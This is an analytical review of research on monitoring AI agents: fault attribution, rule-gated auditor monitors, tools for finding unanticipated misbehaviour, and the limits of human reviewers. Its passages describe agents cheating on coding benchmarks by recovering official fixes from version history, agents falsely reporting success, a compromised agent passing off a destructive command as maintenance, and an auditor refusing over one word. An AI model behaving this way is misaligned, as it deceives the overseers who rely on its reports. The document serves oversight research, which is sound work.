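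Suppose two faults are possible at the refund desk. The order worker may send the wrong record, or the manager may miscopy the right one. A sensor on the order worker's reply detects only the first fault, so its sensitivities to the two faults are (1, 0). Sensors on the refund and on the final confirmation detect both faults equally, so each has sensitivities (1, 1).

A sensor with sensitivities (p, q) contributes a matrix with rows (p², pq) and (pq, q²). With η = 0.1, the two possible pairs compare as follows.

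| Stages observed | Sensitivities | Matrix rows after adding η | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund and confirmation | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (2.1, 2) and (2, 2.1) | 2.1 × 2.1 − 2 × 2 = 0.41 |
| Order worker's reply and refund | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (2.1, 1) and (1, 1.1) | 2.1 × 1.1 − 1 × 1 = 1.31 |

The logarithm preserves the order, so the rule picks the second pair, the order worker's reply and the refund. If the reply reads 0 and the refund reads 1, the manager miscopied the number. If the refund and the confirmation both read 1, either fault could be responsible. A rule that added up the squared sensitivities would pick this duplicate pair, because its total is 4 and the useful pair's is only 3.

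The same desk would need only one monitor to detect these faults, since both affect the refund. A second monitor would add nothing to the coverage measure used for placing monitors, but finding out which agent made the mistake requires a second observation, at a point that only one of the faults affects.

### Results on three sets of runs

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested AgentSoV on three datasets. The first has 103 failed runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a single agent called tools. The second has 54 failed runs from Magentic-One. In both, the agents made the mistakes on their own. The third comes from *Aegis* (2025), which plants faults in successful runs and keeps the altered runs that fail. Its 156 test runs each have five agents, several of which may be faulty.

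| Method | Right step, BFCL | Right step, Magentic-One | Exact set of faulty agents, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 11.7% | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.5 reading the whole trace | 16.5% | 31.5% | 16.5% |
| AgentSoV without carry-over (F = 0) | 27.6% | 35.9% | 46.7% |
| AgentSoV | 37.5% | 39.3% | 46.8% |

On BFCL, AgentSoV located about 39 of the 103 causes and GPT-5.5 located 17. On Magentic-One, the difference was only about four runs out of 54. AgentSoV was also faster, taking 0.024 seconds per BFCL run on a laptop processor, compared with 5.3 seconds for GPT-5.5.

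The row without carry-over tests the central idea that errors travel from stage to stage. Tracking errors across stages helped most on BFCL and made almost no difference on AEGIS, although the paper attributes the AEGIS result to modelling how faults spread between agents.

On AEGIS, AgentSoV's first choice was a faulty agent in 89.7% of runs, but a random guess succeeds in 44.9%. Identifying the exact set of faulty agents is a stricter test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that calling every agent faulty tied GPT-4.1 on a common score for AEGIS but trailed it by 19 points on the exact set.

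The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to GPT-5.5. The BFCL and Magentic-One runs come from the benchmark in *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which discarded every run on which four language models, including GPT-5, agreed about whether and where an error had occurred. That removed many of the runs that are easy for language models. AgentSoV's BFCL version also had matrices designed for the four types of failure in that dataset, though its accuracy was still 35.3% when the researchers replaced the matrix for faults with a neutral one.

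The researchers then limited how many stages AgentSoV could observe. On Magentic-One, observing 10% of the stages gave the same accuracy as observing all of them. BFCL required much broader coverage, possibly because a failed tool call shows up mainly at the stage where it happens, whereas a wrong fact from a web search affects many later stages.

The Magentic-One result is promising for operators with few monitors, but it comes from 54 runs, so losing two correct answers would lower accuracy by less than four points. Full observation was also a weak baseline, locating only 39.3% of the causes. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that guesses from position alone. Chen and colleagues found that failures in Magentic-One cluster in the early steps, so a model that tends to name early stages could do fairly well while observing very little.

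### When another observation hurts

Zhang, Xu and colleagues hid the outputs of one agent at a time. On AEGIS, hiding Agent 4 reduced accuracy the most, but hiding Agent 1 or Agent 5 improved it. Observing an extra agent can therefore reduce accuracy, whereas the log-determinant score never falls when a sensor is added, because adding the sensor's matrix cannot lower the determinant.

An extra reading can cause a model to identify the wrong agent if the model's estimate of the reading's normal variation is wrong. Suppose the order worker makes a mistake that shows up as a deviation of 2. The policy worker has made no mistake, but its answers vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 3. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both, it attributes the failure to whichever worker deviates more. The policy worker's deviation exceeds 2 in about half of all runs, and in those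 runs the model identifies the wrong agent.

Hiding the policy worker's outputs would prevent this mistake but make that worker's own faults harder to find. A better remedy is to measure how much each agent normally varies on harmless runs and divide its deviations by that amount. The policy worker would then look more suspicious than the order worker in only about 5% of runs. The simplest version of AgentSoV assumes the same normal variation at every stage, which may explain part of the AEGIS result. Chance may also explain part of it, because the researchers tried hiding each of five agents. The improvement is worth confirming on new runs before an operator stops observing an agent.

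This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that fuller records help. Their records showed the auditor what each agent had seen before it acted, which is direct evidence of whether the agent made an error or inherited it. By contrast, another agent's output may be only another symptom of the failure.

Language models may also miss the cause of a failure when the trace is long. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 found the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. Longer runs also have more steps to choose from, so the drop doesn't prove that the extra text confused the model. But when GPT-5 read the runs one step at a time, its overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, though it used more than three times as many tokens.

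### Known failures and linear effects

These accuracy figures cover only failed runs whose cause people have already identified. At the refund desk, the checking worker reported the kettle run as a success, so nobody would look for a cause until the customer complained. The figures also don't measure how often AgentSoV would name a culprit in a harmless run, which matters if 990 of 1,000 runs are harmless.

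AgentSoV's equations are linear, so doubling an error doubles its effect. Many safeguards aren't linear. If a person must approve refunds above $1,000, a mistaken refund of $50 goes through but one of $5,000 gets stopped, so the larger error does less damage. No choice of F can represent that. The researchers list nonlinear models as future work.

Even under these conditions, AgentSoV's first choice was wrong in more than 60% of runs on BFCL and Magentic-One, so an operator shouldn't use it to choose automatically which agent to repair or switch off. It is more useful as a guide for a person reading the trace.

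### What a shortlist saves a reader

AgentSoV ranks the steps by how likely they are to be the cause of the failure, so a person can read the most suspicious ones first. The success rate of random guessing implies that a typical run in these two datasets has about eight candidate steps. Someone who reads eight steps in random order and stops at the cause reads 4.5 steps on average.

The table shows how far a ranking reduces this. Its figures were calculated assuming that the reader recognises the cause on sight, that second and third place are equally likely to hold it, and that the ranking is no help beyond the top three. The last row is for a version of AgentSoV trained on runs with labelled faults.

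| Ranking | Cause in top three, BFCL | Cause in top three, Magentic-One | Average steps read, BFCL | Average steps read, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.2% | 40.8% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3% | 51.6% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| AgentSoV | 62.5% | 54.1% | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AgentSoV trained with labels | 64.3% | 65.6% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

AgentSoV therefore saves the reader a little over one step per run on BFCL and one on Magentic-One. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is less than half a step, much smaller than its lead in first choices. Training AgentSoV with labels hardly changes the result on BFCL but helps on Magentic-One, even though the version trained with labels names the exact step slightly less often on both.

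The shortlist is more useful when there are more failed runs than anyone can read. With time for 24 steps, a person could read three complete runs and find three causes. If they instead read only the top three steps of each of eight runs, they would find between 4.3 and 5.2 causes, depending on the dataset and the version of AgentSoV.

But a reader may not recognise the cause without its context, such as the customer's request in the kettle run. If the reader needs the request too, they must read four steps per run instead of three. The same 24 steps then cover six runs and reveal 3.2 to 3.9 causes, which removes most of the advantage over reading three complete runs.

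A shortlist of three is also unlikely to work as well on the refund desk's 40-message runs, where three messages picked at random would include the cause 7.5% of the time. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a measure better suited to long runs, the share of causes that fall within the top 20% of ranked items. At the refund desk, the top 20% would be eight messages.

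An operator could also give the reader a continuous passage of the trace, which supplies some of the context. On Who&When's long runs, GPT-4o named the exact step in only 4.4% of cases when it read the whole trace, but its guess was within five steps of the cause in 43%. The eleven steps around such a guess are about a quarter of a 40-message run. The success rate could be lower for a run of that length, because some runs in the test were so short that eleven steps covered most of them.

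## Recorded traces and the screening of what people read

A shortlist of suspicious steps helps only once someone knows that a run has failed. At the refund desk, nobody knows which ten of the day's 1,000 runs are harmful, and the reviewers have time to read only ten. Investigators of a known incident can also have more to read than they have time for. Three researchers wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) about the July attack on Hugging Face. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.) They had about 1,300 very long transcripts as well as the agents' messages, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

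### Cheap rules before a model auditor

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang and colleagues screen agents' actions with a set of low-compute rules, called the gate. A model auditor then inspects only the actions that match a rule.

A single-event rule depends only on the pending action, such as its type or the words in its arguments. A sequence rule also requires something earlier in the trace, for example that the agent read sensitive data before trying to send data out. At the refund desk, a single-event rule could select every refund above $500. A sequence rule could select any refund in a run where the order worker found more than one recent order, which would have included the kettle refund.

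When a rule fires, the system holds the action while an auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in these experiments, reviews it. The auditor receives the task, a description of the rule and the agent's recent records, including its reasoning and any messages from other agents. It then labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the run, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

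Another model, the optimiser, writes the rules. It starts from a single rule that selects every action that could change something or send information out, together with general instructions for the auditor. In each round, it looks at missed harmful runs and false alarms, then proposes new rules and new instructions together. The system keeps a revision only if it increases

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − λ × C/C₀

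where C is the average number of tokens per run, C₀ is the same figure for the starting version, and λ sets how much tokens matter. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so halving the starting token use counts as much as five percentage points of detection.

Five rounds of tuning on 80 runs, half of them harmful, raised the monitor's detection rate from 47.5% to 95.0% and its false alarm rate from 5.0% to 7.5%, while reducing token use from 34,300 to 15,700 per run. The score, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate and a tenth of token use relative to the untuned monitor, rose from 0.325 to 0.829 (0.950 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3).

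### Results on new tasks

The test used 149 runs on tasks that had played no part in the tuning.

| Monitor | Harmful runs detected | False alarms | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 30 of 81 (37.0%) | 9 of 68 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 59 of 81 (72.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

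The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing but detected seven fewer harmful runs. Full auditing detected ten harmful runs that the gated monitor missed, so the gated monitor must have detected three that full auditing missed. In five of the ten, no rule selected the action that revealed the harm. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log identified only by element number, so the rules could not distinguish which button the agent had pressed. A more informative log would fix that with almost no overhead. In the other five, the auditor received the relevant actions but rated them too leniently.

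Before tuning, the gate sent the auditor about four-fifths as many actions as full auditing inspected, but it detected less than half as many harmful runs. Skipping a fifth of the actions is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so much of the improvement from tuning probably came from better instructions for the auditor.

The low false-alarm rate is less certain than the saving in tokens. It rests on four runs, and full auditing had only four more. On 74 other runs set aside for validation, the tuned monitor flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs (24.2%), even though most of those tasks were also in the tuning set. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harmless runs that repeatedly looked suspicious to the auditor.

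The runs come from a public benchmark described in *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), where leading models behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of tasks. All the runs also had fairly clear outcomes, because Zhang and colleagues kept only those on which a rule-based check of the final state and a model judge agreed. They left out runs in which the agent attempted something unsafe without completing it. Real traffic includes those cases, which are likely to be harder for a monitor.

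### Refusals and accumulated suspicion

Sometimes the auditor model refused to answer because the trace contained harmful material. One refusal depended on a single word in a task that asked the agent to take screenshots "silently" every few seconds. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection, a cautious policy called failing closed. Of the gated monitor's 59 detections, 14 were based only on a refusal.

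| How the experimenters score a run | Gated: detection | Gated: false alarms | Every action: detection | Every action: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 72.8% | 5.9% | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Ignore refusals | at least 55.6% | at least 4.4% | at least 64.2% | at least 8.8% |
| Ignore accumulated suspicion | 63.0% | 4.4% | 61.7% | 7.4% |

The figures that exclude refusals are lower bounds because auditing stopped at the first refusal, and the auditor might have flagged a later action in the same run.

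Treating refusals as detections worked well in this test because they occurred in 14 harmful runs and only one harmless run. It would work less well where harm is rare. At the same rates, the refund desk would have refusals in about 1.7 harmful runs and 15 harmless runs a day, so roughly nine in ten refusals would be false alarms. The estimate for harmless runs is based on only one refusal, but an operator should at least record refusals separately, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

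The rule that three suspicious verdicts flag a run matters even more to the comparison. It accounts for eight of the gated monitor's detections and 16 of full auditing's. Without it, the gated monitor does slightly better on both rates, so full auditing's entire advantage in detection comes from this rule. This is probably because full auditing makes about eight calls per run, which gives it more chances to collect three suspicious verdicts.

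Harmless runs have those extra chances too. Suppose the auditor finds 5% of harmless actions suspicious, independently of each other. A run with eight audited actions has a 0.6% chance of getting at least three suspicious verdicts, while a run with 40 has a 32% chance. An operator with long traces would have to raise the limit or count suspicious verdicts per action. On the 74 validation runs, the rule added two detections and five false alarms, so even with short traces its value depends on the mix of work.

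Anthropic's Claude Code handles repeated alarms differently. When its check refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. Only repeated refusals reach the user. The limit on refusals in a row is less sensitive to session length, but longer sessions are still more likely to reach the limit of 20 refusals in total.

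### Two simulated attacks, ten runs each

Zhang and colleagues also built two small multi-agent systems. In the first, an outside attacker sends messages meant to make the system disclose a secret key. In the second, a compromised agent asks another to run a command that destroys a data store, describing the command as routine maintenance. Each system produced ten attacked runs and ten harmless ones.

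The auditor caught all ten attacks in each system at the harmful action itself and raised no false alarms, both with and without the gate. The gate cut tokens per run by 82% in the first system, from 72,200 to 13,100, and by 86% in the second, from 27,300 to 3,800. Most of the reduction came from harmless runs, and in the second system the gate never fired on them.

That saving may not carry over to the refund desk. The harmless runs in these tests contained no legitimate sensitive operations, whereas the desk makes legitimate payments all day, so a rule that selected every refund would be triggered in most runs.

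Ten detections out of ten are also weaker evidence than they look. The bound for ten clean runs applies here too, so a monitor that catches only 74% of such attacks could still have caught all ten. The usual formula for error bars is no help here, since it gives 100% plus or minus zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) discusses this failure and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends for yes-or-no results. When all n cases are successes, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is

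n / (n + 3.84)

For n = 10, this is 72%. By the same formula, ten harmless runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 28%, which would mean about 275 false alarms a day at the refund desk. The interval also covers only repetitions of the same attack on the same system, so it can't be used to predict how the monitor would do against a different attack.

### Harmful runs found in a day's reading

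The important figure for a reviewer is the review yield, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure. We calculated the figures here by applying their test rates to the refund desk's ten harmful and 990 harmless runs.

The gated monitor would flag about 7.3 harmful runs and 58 harmless ones, or 66 in total. Full auditing would flag about 8.2 harmful runs and 117 harmless ones, or 125. If reviewers read flagged runs in random order and stop when there are none left, they find the following numbers of harmful runs per day.

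| Runs read per day | With the gated monitor | With full auditing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| 66 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| 112 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 125 | 7.3 | 8.2 |

When people read ten flagged runs, they find about 70% more harmful ones with the gated monitor than with full auditing, even though the gated monitor detects fewer harmful runs overall. Both monitors flag far more runs than anyone can read, so the share of flags that are correct matters more than the number of harmful runs flagged. That share is 11% for the gated monitor and 6.5% for full auditing. People who read runs at random find one harmful run every ten days.

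The two monitors draw level when readers of the full audit's flags have found as many harmful runs as the gated monitor flags in total:

crossover = 7.28 × 125 / 8.15 ≈ 112 readings a day

The gated monitor gives the higher yield below that number, and full auditing does above it. If reviewers read unflagged runs at random after finishing the gated monitor's 66 flags, the crossover rises only to about 114. If the operator ignores accumulated suspicion, there is no crossover, because the gated monitor then has both the higher detection rate and the lower false-alarm rate.

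The calculation assumes perfect readers, but real ones tire and make mistakes. It also assumes that rates measured on simulated office tasks carry over to refunds, and the false-alarm rate is the least secure of these. For four false alarms in 68 runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 2.3% to 14.2%. At the desk, the low end would mean 23 false alarms a day and 2.4 harmful runs found in ten readings, and the high end would mean 140 false alarms and 0.5 harmful runs found. For full auditing, ten readings would find 1.2 harmful runs at the low end of its corresponding range and 0.4 at the high end. With the rates from the validation runs, the gated monitor would flag about 248 runs a day, and ten readings would find 0.3 harmful ones. The ranking of the two monitors is therefore plausible but not established.

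False alarms also delay customers, in addition to taking up reviewers' reading time. Because this system stops an agent as soon as it flags a run, about 58 customers a day would wait for a legitimate refund, and the reviewers could clear only a few of those cases.

The desk's monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% for ten readings to cover all its flags. In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made the general argument about software that detects network intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1%.

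Screening can also help when it leaves people more time for each case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites research on covert misbehaviour in which escalating selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with reviewing every case, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### A better target for tuning

The score J gives one percentage point of detection the same weight as one point of false alarms. That is reasonable for a test set with about as many harmful runs as harmless ones. At the refund desk, an extra point of detection catches one more harmful run every ten days, on average, while an extra point of false alarms flags ten more harmless runs every day.

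Suppose the optimiser proposes a revision that raises detection by ten points and false alarms by nine, with no change in tokens. J improves, so the system keeps the revision. The desk then receives one more flagged run that is harmful and 89 more that are harmless, and the number of harmful runs it finds in ten readings drops from 1.1 to 0.5. An operator could instead have the system keep whichever revision finds the most harmful runs in a fixed number of readings, after weighting the development runs to match the expected prevalence of harmful runs.

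The same monitor can give very different yields at different thresholds. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false successes, runs in which an agent reports that it has finished the job but the database shows otherwise. The kettle run is one example. The data came from customer-service simulations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and included 616 false successes and 8,146 real successes. Advani's detector counts words and word pairs in the trace and passes the counts to a set of decision trees, which takes about a millisecond per run.

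Advani reports what reviewers would receive if the detector flagged the top 5%, 10% or 20% of runs. For the last two columns of the table, we converted these results to the refund desk, where harmful runs are rarer.

| Share flagged in the test | Detection rate | Flags that are correct | Flags a day at the desk | Harmful runs found in ten readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 20 | 2.6 |
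| 10% | 72% | 50% | 60 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 156 | 0.6 |

The strictest threshold misses half of the harmful runs but still gives by far the best yield for ten readings. An operator should therefore have a monitor produce a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so that people can read the highest-scoring runs first and stop when their time runs out.

These rates are probably too high for unfamiliar tasks. The detector's AUROC was 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data and 0.94 when the same tasks could appear in both training and testing. If the scores of harmful and harmless runs followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 would give the 72% detection in the table, and 0.83 would give only about 40%.

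Language models did much worse at this task. Advani tested five of them with several kinds of instructions, and the best combination of model and instructions had an AUROC of 0.64. Confident closing messages misled them. At a 10% flag rate, the best judge detected 13% of false successes. Its flags were correct more often than the detector's, at 58%, but nearly half of the runs in its test set were false successes, compared with 7% in the detector's. At that 7% rate, only about one in nine of the judge's flags would be correct. The judges were all models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

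A detector like this needs labelled examples. One trained on airline tasks and tested on the shop, or the other way round, had an AUROC of at most 0.70. Using 50 to 100 labelled cases of each kind raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. At the refund desk, finding 50 harmful runs by reading at random would take about 500 days. Reading the runs that the gated monitor flags would shorten this to about 45 days, but would find only the kinds of harm that monitor already detects.

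Anthropic reports a similar tradeoff for Claude Code, where the full check raises fewer false alarms than its quick first stage alone but misses more overeager actions. The first stage misses 6.6% of overeager actions and flags 8.5% of harmless ones, while the full check misses 17% and flags 0.4%. If ten of 10,000 actions were overeager and the rest harmless, the first stage would flag about nine overeager actions and 850 harmless ones, and the full check would flag about eight and 40.

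### Finding harm that nobody has described

Rules, labelled examples and audit instructions all depend on someone's idea of what harm looks like, so they can miss harm that doesn't fit that idea. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a coding agent that was supposed to fix a software fault but searched the project's version history and found the official fix. When asked to judge this action, Claude Opus 4.6 classified it as a routine step in an investigation. It identified the problem only after the researchers had described the trick.

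The tool Hodoscope searches for behaviour that distinguishes one group of runs from others, and a person then decides whether that behaviour is harmful. The groups might be different models working on the same tasks, or one model working on different tasks.

A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, without names of files or projects. A second model turns each summary into a vector, and the tool places the vectors on a flat map where similar actions lie close together. For each point p on the map, it then calculates

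difference(p) = density of the chosen group at p − average density of the other groups at p

If a group has a density of 0.17 at some point and two other groups have 0.01 and 0.03, the difference between the first group's density and the average of the other two is 0.15. The map shows large differences in red, and a reviewer can click on individual actions to read them.

The tool can also produce a reading list. It puts the action with the largest difference first, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score. The score is a weight based on the difference, multiplied by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. An action with a weight of 0.9 that lies 0.1 away from a listed one scores 0.09, and an action with a weight of 0.5 that lies 1.0 away scores 0.5, so the tool picks the second. Including distance in the score keeps the reader from seeing the same behaviour over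 and over.

Zhong and colleagues tested the list on three sets of coding runs. In Commit0, where agents rewrite code removed from a project, they compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models. In ImpossibleBench, they compared GPT-5's runs on ordinary tasks with its runs on impossible ones, which an agent can pass only by cheating. In SWE-bench, where agents fix software bugs, they compared iQuest-Coder with four other models. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

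| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of the group's actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Position of first harmful action: Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Position without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Position in random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Harmful actions in first 20: Hodoscope | 5.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Harmful actions in first 20: random order | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

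Hodoscope's reading list reached the first harmful action 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. Its advantage was smaller over the first 20 actions, which included roughly twice as many harmful ones as random reading on Commit0 and SWE-bench and six times as many on ImpossibleBench. The list is designed to show many kinds of behaviour, so it is more useful for learning what is going wrong than for finding every case.

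The positions also count only readings within the group where the harm occurred. A reviewer who doesn't know which of 15 models is cheating might have to read the first action from each. That takes up to 15 readings instead of one, which is still little work for a discovery of this kind.

Nobody had previously noticed that agents on the Commit0 benchmark could recover the deleted code from the project's history. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports that after the benchmark's operators removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 tasks. If so, each of those four models solved only two fewer tasks, and some of the losses could be chance.

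Once a way of cheating is known, operators can describe it in a monitor's instructions. Zhong and colleagues put six examples of cheating into the instructions of model judges for ImpossibleBench. This raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68 but lowered the stronger GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.97 to 0.93. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have made it worse at detecting other kinds of cheating, so operators should test new instructions before using them.

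Hodoscope needs a sensible comparison group. The refund desk could compare the week after a software update with the week before, which might reveal new behavior in the payment worker. But if the order worker has always mixed up orders at the same rate, the comparison would not reveal it. A mistake that happens in only a few runs may also not form a visible cluster, and only about ten of the desk's 40,000 messages are harmful. The summaries would also hide the error in the kettle run, because they would describe refunding a kettle and refunding a coat the same way, as something like "issued a refund".

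For an operator without a comparison group, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests simpler signals for choosing transcripts, such as error messages, runs that nearly reached their step limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. It also recommends reading the messages around a suspicious moment, such as the five turns before and five after, which is often more useful than reading the whole transcript. In the kettle run, the five turns before the refund might include the customer's request for the coat.

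## Human reviewers in simulation, experiment and practice

We have assumed so far that the refund desk's reviewers recognise every harmful run they read, so that by reading ten runs flagged by the gated monitor each day they find about 1.1 harmful ones. Real reviewers would find fewer, because they get tired, disagree about what counts as harmful and overlook faults in work that looks finished.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

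Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a person who approves or rejects the actions of a coding agent. An automatic check, the guard, gives each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the guard escalates the rest. The reviewer judges the first C items perfectly and then becomes less reliable. The probability of catching a dangerous action at position ℓ in the queue is

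r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 items, half of those at position 50, and a fifth of those from position 65 onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, most of them hard to judge. Turan labeled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should have been blocked. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it pass or the reviewer wrongly approves it.

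| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if all actions are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer's capacity is 25, escalating 80 actions lets about 35 dangerous ones through, and escalating all 125 lets about 47 through. The extra escalations use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous actions later in the queue. When Turan left out fatigue and counted only the losses from the guard's decisions, escalating almost everything minimized those losses, because the guard couldn't reliably tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

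The harm from escalating too much follows from the assumed formula. Turan acknowledges not having observed any tired reviewers. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, even after a break. But a floor of 20% isn't especially pessimistic, since the paid testers in Anthropic's trial stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Turan adds that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the simulation probably understates how much danger gets through.

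The order of the queue matters as well as its length. If the reviewer with a capacity of 25 read all 125 actions but saw the 83 dangerous ones first, only 37% of the danger would get through by the same formula, less than at the best escalation rate in the table. No real guard ranks actions that well, and a blocking check has to take them as they arrive. But people who read stored traces can choose their order, and putting the most suspicious items first reduces the harm from a long queue.

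We can also apply the formula to the refund desk's 400 messages a day. One simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch 29% of the harmful messages. Four reviewers with 100 messages each would catch 56%, and sixteen with 25 each would catch them all. These figures treat a message as equivalent to one of Turan's actions. If a complete run counts as one item instead, a single person who reads ten runs a day stays within capacity. Nobody has measured which assumption is more accurate.

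A high volume of escalations can exhaust reviewers whatever its cause. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognise their own fatigue. They also warn that people who leave the work to agents gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. Rotation between review shifts wouldn't prevent that, so they want organisations to preserve those skills too. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation but doesn't test these remedies.

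### Disagreement about what is dangerous

The simulation also needs someone to decide which actions are dangerous. To see how debatable the labels were, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

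kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, raters who agree 71% of the time when chance alone would give 40% have a kappa of 0.31/0.60, or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

The cautious and strict roles agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic role agreed less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic role labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious role labelled 45 safe. The majority label of the three roles matched Turan's label 74% of the time.

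Such differences can greatly change a reported safety figure. Suppose a guard stops exactly the 38 actions that the pragmatic role considers unsafe. Its detection rate is 100% by the pragmatic role's labels, but at most 48% by the cautious role's labels, which mark 80 actions as unsafe. An operator who publishes a detection rate should therefore also publish the rule the labellers followed.

The kappa of 0.52 doesn't measure how much people would disagree, because the roles came from instructions written to make them differ. Real reviewers at one company might agree more, especially if they share a written policy, or less if they don't. Even the experts who labelled the failed runs in Who&When were unsure about some of their labels.

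### What 36 programmers missed

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

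Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first of two rounds, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. An operator who asked for a second opinion only on reviews with a confidence rating of 3 or lower would have covered nine of the 43 misses.

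In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check, but in 23 of these the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

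Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. They lost the most cases at the start, when they decided what to test. Reviewers at the refund desk face the same difficulty. They will probably approve the kettle run if they ask whether it looks all right, but they will find the error if they ask whether the refunded item is the one the customer named.

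Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. The share of cases with extra checks stayed at about 91%, so the improvement seems to have come from better checks. Familiarity with the tasks may explain part of it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

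Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The longer figure includes the time they needed to repair the code, so the difference does not by itself justify setting a minimum reading time.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Alertness may therefore fade after a single good result, which would be worrying for a queue of mostly harmless runs. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants fixed about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before it (39%).

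If the desk's reviewers also recognised 39% of the harmful runs they read, they would find about 0.4 harmful runs in the ten flagged runs they read each day, instead of 1.1.

### Whether a second reader helps

Having two people read each run helps less if both tend to miss the same faults. The experiment suggests that they would, because participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

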